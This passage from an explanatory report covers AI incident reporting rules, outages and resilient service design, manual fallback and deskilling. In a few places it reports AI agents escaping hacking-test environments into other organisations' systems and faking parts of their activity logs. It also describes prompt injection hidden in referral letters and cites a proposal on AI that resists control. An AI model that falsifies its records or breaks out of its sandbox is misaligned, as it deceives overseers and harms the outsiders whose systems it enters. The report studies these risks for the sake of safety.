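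The omission mattered because another driver largely caused the first impact, while the dragging was a failure of Cruise's own software. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. A video showed what had happened in this case, but an authority that receives only the company's written summary may have nothing to check it against.

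A report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to. First accounts are often incomplete, even when a company is trying to be accurate. In August, OpenAI disclosed in a fuller account that its agents had also entered systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs and to a user of another service.

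Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether anything similar had happened before. The Commission has published a template for reports on the most powerful models and can fine companies that supply incomplete information. New York's new office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident. These powers would be most useful with a duty to preserve the agents' logs, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity records.

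### When reports double and harm does not

Suppose AI models in a region's hospitals harm 1,000 patients a year and staff report 14% of the cases, as in the inspector general's study. The authority receives 140 reports. The next year it introduces a simpler form, and staff report 28% of the cases, or 280. A newspaper announces that harm from AI has doubled, although the models harmed 1,000 patients in both years.

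The number of reports equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that people report. If the hospitals had cut the harm to 700 cases while the share rose to 40%, the authority would also have received 280 reports. An official who judged hospitals by their report counts would then punish them for improving, and staff would learn to report less.

A car manufacturer whose vehicles send crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it will report more even if its cars are equally safe. NHTSA warns against using its crash counts to compare companies, both for this reason and because the counts aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars have driven.

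Measuring harm requires looking for it independently of the reports, as the random check of referral letters suggested earlier would do. If doctors reread 500 letters a year and found ten misplaced ones each year, the doubling in reports probably came from the new form. But a sample this small could miss a moderate change. A 30% improvement would reduce the number of misplaced letters from ten to about seven, and chance could easily produce the same drop.

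### Confidential reports and compulsory ones

After the TWA crash, the United States created a confidential system for reporting aviation mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

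The system has received more than two million reports and sends out warnings about hazards such as confusing charts. No trial has measured how many crashes it prevented, and flying became safer for many other reasons in the same decades. Its clearest achievement is collecting so many reports of events that left no wreckage and that only the people involved would have known about.

AI companies could copy some of this, but removing names would protect them less. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report from one of them can be anonymous, whereas a report about an unreleased model that escaped from a hacking test would point to two or three companies, and people in the industry would soon guess which. Protection would probably work better for individuals, such as the engineer who ignored an alert, than for the company. There is also less reason to excuse a company that has harmed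 an outsider and gains financially from keeping quiet.

The best evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states before and after adoption. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. The true effect might be a little larger, since people who get a warning may also be more likely to report a theft.

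Six per cent is modest, and identity theft differs from an AI agent breaking into a company. But the laws work partly by warning victims, who can then close an account or change a password. SB 53 requires a report to the state but not to the victims. The two organisations that had missed Claude's intrusions could start checking their systems only because Anthropic chose to tell them. A duty to notify victims quickly would be useful even if the authority never investigated.

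Aviation requires reports of accidents and accepts confidential reports of near misses. The same division would suit AI. Companies should have to report intrusions and serious harm, with penalties for omissions, while staff could report near misses in confidence. The 2026 break-ins should fall under mandatory reporting even though nobody was injured, because the agents had entered other people's systems.

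### Databases built from the news

Public databases fill some of the gap left by confidential filings. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) has an AI-written summary, with an explanation of why the monitor classed the event as an incident or hazard. Anyone can read the entry, and the company involved can't keep it out of the database. But the monitor can include only what journalists have found, so it will list a famous company's failure long before a hospital's misplaced letters. Its totals also rise when newspapers become more interested in AI.

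Official filings can include technical details and events that never reached the press, but they leave out whatever companies fail to notice or decide not to report. Comparing the filings with a database of news reports can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. For example, an authority might have 60 incidents on file and a news database 40, with 12 appearing in both. The news database would then contain 20% of the authority's incidents. If it also contained 20% of all incidents, the total would be about 200, although the two lists together contain only 88.

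This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, so the method probably underestimates the total. Researchers also need enough detail to match entries across the two lists. The anonymised totals that California plans to publish won't provide it, but the state could let a few researchers confidentially compare its files with news reports.

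Incident databases don't necessarily help a hospital decide what to do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these databases sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy. A hospital manager who looks up cases of misplaced referral letters would want to know what other hospitals changed and whether the problem came back.

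## Designing services that keep running when an AI component fails

A hospital that hears an AI model has misplaced another hospital's referral letters usually can't fix the model, because the developer controls it. But the hospital can design its own service so that a bad answer delays a letter by an hour instead of leaving an urgent patient waiting for months.

### Four kinds of failure

An AI component can stop, slow down, give wrong answers that look right, or follow an attacker's instructions. If a model that handles a hospital's letters stops, the hospital's software gets an error and can switch to a spare at once. A slowdown is harder to notice because the model still answers while letters pile up.

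A spare model doesn't help if the main one marks a suspected cancer as routine. The answer arrives on time and in the right format, so nothing triggers a switch to the spare. The same is true if someone hides instructions in a letter to make the model copy other patients' details into its summary. Even if the hospital did switch, the spare would read the same letter and might follow the same instructions. To catch wrong answers and attacks, the hospital therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as having a doctor reread a random sample of letters.

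One fault can cause several kinds of failure. On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection model. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the company's newer software, which crashed, so visitors to many websites, including ChatGPT, got error pages. The older software kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

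### Time-outs, simple rules and limits

The simplest protection is a time-out with a default action. The hospital's software sends a letter to the model and waits, say, 20 seconds. If the model doesn't respond, the software marks the letter as urgent until somebody reads it, because a delay could be fatal and an unnecessary check takes only a few minutes. The safe default depends on the service. A bank should hold a large payment if its fraud model doesn't respond, but a fire exit should open if its face-recognition lock fails. The software should also limit how often it retries, since thousands of customers retrying at once can keep an overloaded service down.

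If the model stays unavailable, a short list of rules can do part of its work. The software could put any letter containing "suspected cancer" at the top and leave the rest in order of arrival. Such rules miss unusual wording, but they run on the hospital's own computer and staff can predict their mistakes. Engineers call this graceful degradation, because the service gets worse but keeps its most important function.

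A second supplier's model would sort the letters better than the rules, but it would need more upkeep. The hospital would have to adapt its instructions to the second model, test it on old letters and repeat the test whenever either model changes. It should also send the second model some real work every week, so that it can catch a problem such as an expired account before an outage.

Limits on what the component may do reduce the damage from wrong answers and attacks. The hospital could let the model move a letter up the queue but never down, and give it no way to send data outside. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Cloudflare outage in February 2026 that a limit might have contained. An automatic clean-up job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks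 before engineers stopped it, and the disruption lasted six hours. The job was ordinary software, but a rule against removing more than 20 blocks without approval would restrain an AI agent just as well.

### Automatic halts

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling because of news or because of an error. Individual firms also need a way to halt their own trading. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

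The hospital can build a similar halt. Suppose the model normally marks 12% of letters as urgent. In a batch of 200, that is 24 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or 4.6. If the software stops the model whenever it marks fewer than ten letters in a batch as urgent, chance alone will trigger the halt in fewer than one batch in a thousand. This would catch an update that changed how the model treats every letter, but not a single misjudged letter about a patient with cancer. Staff would have to sort the letters by hand until the model restarted.

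Halts can make things worse if people react to them. In January 2016, China began halting share trading when the market fell by 5% and again at 7%, and investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the scheme. AI agents that trade shares could also react to a threshold, which isn't a risk with referral letters.

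Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic halts for AI systems that slip out of human control by accident, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. He prefers deliberate, escalating measures against an AI that resists, because it would adapt to its operators' actions. The distinction makes sense, but operators may not know at first which case they face. The proposal also leaves out detection, and automatic halts are unreliable if the measurements that trigger them are inaccurate.

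### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Staged release means giving an update to a few computers first, waiting, and continuing only if they still work. The security company CrowdStrike did this for its main program, but not for the small files that tell the program which new attacks to look for. These files were configuration data, separate from the company's AI models, but an AI supplier can also release a new model without staging it.

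CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of file that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 a new file contained a real test in that field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because it was designed as if the program supplied 21 values. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

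CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes, but many computers were already crashing every time they started and couldn't download the replacement. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a separate key to unlock the disk. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system had fallen far behind.

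The Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled its non-emergency surgery, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024). A later study in *JAMA Network Open* checked hospitals' internet-facing services from outside and estimated that the outage disrupted services at 759 or more American hospitals, about a third of those examined. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were for patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

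CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals. Measuring from outside misses internal systems and can't show whether any patient was harmed. But without the outage, it would be hard to explain why so many services failed on the same morning.

By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows programs were back online, within the normal weekly variation. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

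Staged release delays security patches, which need to be installed quickly. The CrowdStrike file caused crashes almost immediately, so an hour's delay would have been enough to reveal the fault. A change that makes a model slightly worse at recognising urgent letters could take weeks to notice. A hospital can therefore install security patches within hours but spend longer comparing a new model with the old one, if its supplier keeps the old version available.

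### How much a spare helps

Suppose two systems are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. One system alone would be down for about 88 hours a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a power cut. Engineers call this share β. With p as the failure rate of each system, the chance that both are down is

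βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, and the second is 0.009², or about 0.008%. Together they come to about 0.11%, or 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times the figure for independent failures. Adding a third system with the same shared cause would reduce that only to about 8.8 hours. A hospital that already has one spare therefore gains more by removing the shared cause than by buying a second spare.

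Shared causes of failure can be hard to see. Google divides its London cloud region into three zones so that customers can spread a service across them. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the main power to one zone, and a misconfigured controller delayed its return. Haranas lists banks, courts and hospitals among those affected, which suggests that many customers relied on that zone for something important. Distant sites can also fail together. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other regions.

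A spare can also fail because the first failure overloads it. On 12 November 2026 a hidden Windows defect made some of Microsoft's email servers unresponsive. According to Microsoft (2026), planned maintenance, extra Teams traffic and the North American peak combined to trigger the problem. The system automatically redistributed traffic when servers dropped out, and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) calls the result a "cascading failure".

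Failures can cascade when servers have little spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and one fails, the other nine must run at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so they would start to fail too. To guard against this, engineers can leave more spare capacity or make the system refuse some requests early, which disappoints a few users but keeps the service running for the rest.

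The Microsoft 365 outage lasted more than 24 hours. It reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Haranas names police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected customers, and Euronews' *Microsoft outage explained* (2026) adds doctors' surgeries. A surgery that kept its contingency plan and emergency phone list only in its Microsoft account would have lost access to both.

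### When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

Many people keep a second AI service in case the first goes down. On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue for an outage of almost three hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "compute partners" who also used the centre.

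Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Claude and Grok may therefore have failed for the same reason, but neither company has confirmed this. Another possibility, suggested in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (The AI Downside, 2026), is that users leaving one service overloaded the next. ChatGPT did fail more than an hour after Claude, though OpenAI didn't mention a surge in its explanation.

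A rough calculation shows that three services would rarely fail together by chance. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies mainly on user reports, counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in 12 months, averaging about an hour each. If three services each had 22 one-hour outages a year at random times, a given pair would overlap about once in nine years, but all three would be down together only about once in 2,400 years. Real outages can last longer and probably bunch in busy hours, so the true interval between triple outages must be shorter. Still, a link between at least two of the failures is more likely than pure chance.

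Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* ("Three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok"), points out that programmers who used AI agents had no obvious alternative. But the AI Downside notes that Claude's smaller Sonnet model still worked while the larger ones returned errors, so a program set up to fall back on Sonnet could have kept running. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computer would be a more independent backup, because it needs neither the supplier's cloud nor the internet. It might be less accurate, but it only has to sort letters until the main model returns.

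### Different models, the same mistakes

A hospital could also ask several models to sort each letter and take the majority answer. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right.

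*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Using models from different suppliers should therefore help a little. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for their higher scores, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

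√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Averaging three models with r = 0.77 reduces the error by only about 8% compared with using one model. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, and at r = 0.2, averaging three people's estimates would reduce the error by about 32% compared with using one person's. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and GPT-4o is an old model. Some events also surprise everybody, which makes any group's errors more similar.

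These results measure agreement on test questions, not on referral letters, but they are good reason not to treat agreement between two models as proof. A doctor should read the letter if the models disagree, and the hospital still needs a different kind of check when they agree.

### Elections that don't have to trust the software

Election experts call the strongest form of such a check software independence. A voting system has it if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed the idea in 2006. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not qualify, because a recount just reads the same memory. A scanner that counts paper ballots can qualify, because officials can check its count against the ballots.

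Officials can use a risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of ballots instead of recounting them all. Its risk limit is the largest chance that it will accept a wrong result. Suppose a scanner reports that Ahmed beat Baker by 55,000 votes to 45,000, a margin of 10%. The scanner recorded how it read each ballot, so officials can draw a ballot at random and compare the paper with the record.

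If Ahmed didn't really win, the scanner must have overstated his lead by at least 10,000. One ballot can add at most two to the lead, if it is a vote for Baker that the scanner recorded for Ahmed. At least 5,000 of the 100,000 ballots, or 5%, must therefore have wrong records. The chance that a sample of n ballots misses all of them is at most about 0.95ⁿ. For a risk limit of 5%, n must be large enough that

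0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59. A common method starts with about 63 ballots so that it can handle small discrepancies. If the sample shows too many errors, officials draw more ballots and, if necessary, count every ballot by hand. The full hand count then replaces the scanner's result.

The sample size depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters. With a 1% margin, officials would have to compare about 600 paper ballots with the scanner's records. If there is no record of how the scanner read each ballot, they can only check whether a sample of the paper ballots favours Ahmed strongly enough, which takes about 600 ballots on average even with a 10% margin.

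The audit also works only if officials keep the paper ballots secure and the ballots show what voters chose. Hand-marked ballots usually do, but a machine that prints ballots can print the wrong name. In a 2020 experiment at the University of Michigan, researchers programmed machines to do this, and without extra prompting only about 7% of voters reported the error to a poll worker.

Another service can use this kind of check if it keeps evidence that the AI can't change and people can still correct the result when they find an error. A benefits office can keep the original applications and have staff decide a random sample again without seeing the AI's answers. A bank can compare its ledger with other banks' records. The hospital can keep the referral letters. Automatic braking in a car fails the second condition because a later audit can't undo a crash, so it needs limits and an independent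 sensor that work while the car is being driven.

An election audit also protects only one result, so it can ignore errors too small to change the winner, whereas every referral letter matters to the hospital. If doctors reread 300 letters and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model misplaces fewer than about 1% of them overall. In a hospital that receives 50,000 letters a year, that could still mean almost 500 patients.

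### What regulators require

Financial regulators have the most detailed rules on dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical function, it must consider whether the contract would make it too dependent on one supplier. It also needs a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier. Firms must give regulators a register of their technology contracts, so regulators can see which suppliers many firms share.

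In November 2025, EU regulators used these registers to place 19 suppliers under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators can therefore examine Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, which trained the model.

British rules focus more on results. For each important service, a bank must set the longest disruption its customers could tolerate, and since March 2025 it must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. These rules cover AI, although they don't mention it. British regulators have also had powers over critical suppliers since January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any. American banking regulators advised banks in 2023 to plan for the end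 of important contracts, but their guidance doesn't set a limit on supplier concentration.

Rules for infrastructure are less specific. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers to have backups and continuity plans and to manage risks from their suppliers. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it. Neither law requires a hospital to keep a second AI model ready.

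An exit plan and a standby also solve different problems. Moving to another supplier can take months, which is acceptable if the first one raises its prices or goes bankrupt. It doesn't help during a three-hour outage, when only a system that already works can take over. If 30 banks all name the same second supplier, it may not have the capacity to serve them all on the same day, and only a regulator that reads the plans together can see this.

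## Returning work to people when systems fail

If a model and its backup are both down, or staff no longer trust the model's answers, people have to do the work themselves. Many continuity plans say only that staff will "revert to manual procedures". That may be impossible if the model does far more work than the staff could, or if nobody has done the job by hand for years.

### What has to be ready beforehand

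Somebody first has to decide that the system has failed. The plan needs a trigger, such as no answer for 15 minutes or three wrong decisions in a sample, and a named person on every shift who can order the switch to manual work without asking a director. Otherwise staff tend to wait in case the system comes back.

*Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour failure of the records system in a London intensive care unit. The unit had prepared charts that staff could open without the main server or print from designated computers, and it switched to paper and back successfully. Finding out what was broken took longer because parts of the network had also failed and the hospital had no general plan.

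A nurse working on paper still has to know which patients are allergic to penicillin. The hospital therefore needs to copy its lists of patients, drugs and allergies regularly to a computer that works without the network. When the system returns, someone has to enter the paper records before anyone relies on it, or a patient may be given the same dose twice.

A planned outage is an easy way to test these arrangements. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its information system for about 90 minutes, starting at 2 a.m. Staff looked up records in one backup program and issued 22 prescriptions through another, which took almost 19 minutes each on average to carry out. The backup programs worked, but the staff had advance warning and the hospital had chosen its quietest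 hours.

### 10,000 cases and 60 people

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 cases a day, and it has 60 staff who can each decide 25 a day by hand. If the system stops, the staff can decide only 1,500 cases a day, leaving 8,500 undecided. The agency would need 400 trained people to keep up.

After three days the backlog is 25,500 cases. If the system can process 12,000 cases a day once it returns, it can clear only 2,000 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog takes almost 13 days to clear. A three-day failure therefore delays some claimants by more than two weeks.

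The agency can't avoid the backlog, but it can choose who waits. Suppose 400 of each day's cases are urgent, such as a family with no money for food. Staff who take cases in order of arrival will reach 15% of the day's cases, including about 60 urgent ones. Sorting all the cases first, at a minute each, takes 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. The other 39 can still decide 975 cases. If the sorters identify 90% of the urgent cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will flag 840 cases. The other staff can finish all of these, so the agency helps 360 urgent claimants instead of 60.

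Some work can wait without much harm. If 6,000 of the daily cases are renewals, a manager could extend those payments for a month in a single decision. Some people would get money they weren't entitled to, and the renewals would be due again a month later. The agency should settle beforehand who may make that decision and how much overpayment it will accept.

These sums are correct only if staff can still decide 25 cases a day. If they are out of practice and manage only 15, the 39 people left after sorting can decide 585 cases, too few for the 840 that need attention.

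### When attackers forced a return to manual work

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months.

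The fallback worked because the substations still had switches that a person could operate and the companies had people who knew how. A more automated grid with fewer field crews might have taken much longer to restore. The crews also had a fairly simple job. They had to close a limited number of breakers, whereas the benefits agency has to make thousands of separate judgments.

In March 2019, ransomware hit thousands of computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, affecting sites in 40 countries. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. In the meantime, employees worked from paper, and some retired workers came back to help run machines the old way. The smelters kept close to normal output, but much of the division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half capacity in the first days. The attack cost the company roughly $70 million.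 The retired workers could help because they had done the work before computers were introduced, and fewer people will have that experience as those generations die.

The best evidence on how manual working affects people who depend on a service comes from hospitals. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with Medicare claims. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths there rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

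The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients who arrive during an attack, but the attack doesn't affect who was admitted before it. The estimate of deaths is still uncertain because such deaths are rare. It also leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed at a neighbouring hospital. When ransomware struck a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled.

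Ransomware can cut a hospital off from its records, laboratory results and scheduling all at once, so losing one AI model should do less damage. The difference will shrink if hospitals hand more of that work to AI.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it or helping with it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines it more strictly for decisions, by comparing how well people decide without AI after using it repeatedly with how well the same people would have decided had they never used it. Nobody can directly observe how they would have decided, so a good study needs a similar group that never had the AI.

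The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. It had no control group and covered 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

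Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

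Two more figures from the study support the same interpretation. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. A change in the patients or the workload would explain this more easily than a loss of skill would. The doctors also worked without AI in 47% of the later examinations, because the centres switched it on and off by date, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten how. They may have become less attentive on days without it, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse.

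A newer trial found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. After they stopped, it showed no clear change from the starting rate when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

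The trial is evidence against a large loss of skill, though the margin of error for the experienced doctors still includes a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced doctors are a more worrying case, because one might expect them to improve with practice. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the AI kept them from learning.

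### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though few of them practised regularly without aids. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

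The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments. When one altimeter started to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 kept following it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other altimeters that were correct.

The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it is better evidence of what they couldn't do than of what they had lost. Its findings are similar to those of research from the 1970s, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their mental skill. In an office, staff would similarly remember how to fill in the form but have trouble deciding an unusual case.

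Hand-eye skills decline without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, were less precise, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Length of service is therefore a poor guide to which employees could take over at short notice.

The evidence on AI chatbots includes randomised trials, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the difference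 is better described as missed practice than as lost skill. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and some people may have stopped trying.

### Practice and drills

In the same experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference. Better evidence comes from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises. Unrestricted AI help made pupils worse at mathematics afterwards, but a tutor program designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. An employer could apply the same idea by having new staff write down their own decision before they see the model's.

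The obvious way for experienced staff to maintain their skills is to keep doing some of the work. If each of the agency's 60 employees decided five cases a day unaided, they would each spend about an hour and a half and together cover 3% of the cases. None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to such a routine, so nobody knows how much practice is enough. The pilot studies suggest that practice should be recent and include the thinking, since Casner and colleagues doubted that pilots maintain their other skills by steering by hand while a computer shows them where to steer.

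Drills can also be too predictable. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better in Casner's tests than those who didn't, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A South Korean hospital's drill in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* assumed that the records system was down but the network and internal messages still worked. That is a reasonable first exercise, but it leaves out a difficulty that the London unit's staff faced.

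Employers can also discourage practice without meaning to. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that monitoring software will flag their hand-flying contribute to pilots losing manual flying skills. A benefits agency that measures staff by cases per hour would have the same problem, because cases done without software take longer.

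### Why watching catches so few errors

Many organisations expect to keep both safety and skill by having a person watch the AI. People are bad at this, partly because the AI's errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

AI errors also tend to look like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 faulty programs, or 39%. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the misses with a valid rating.

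People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also went longer without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. These results suggest that monitoring a task takes the same skill as doing it, so people who lost that skill would be worse at monitoring as well as at taking over when systems fail.

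A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught the hidden fault 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but only once out of 11 when they had a correct program in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better displays may help less than their designers hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

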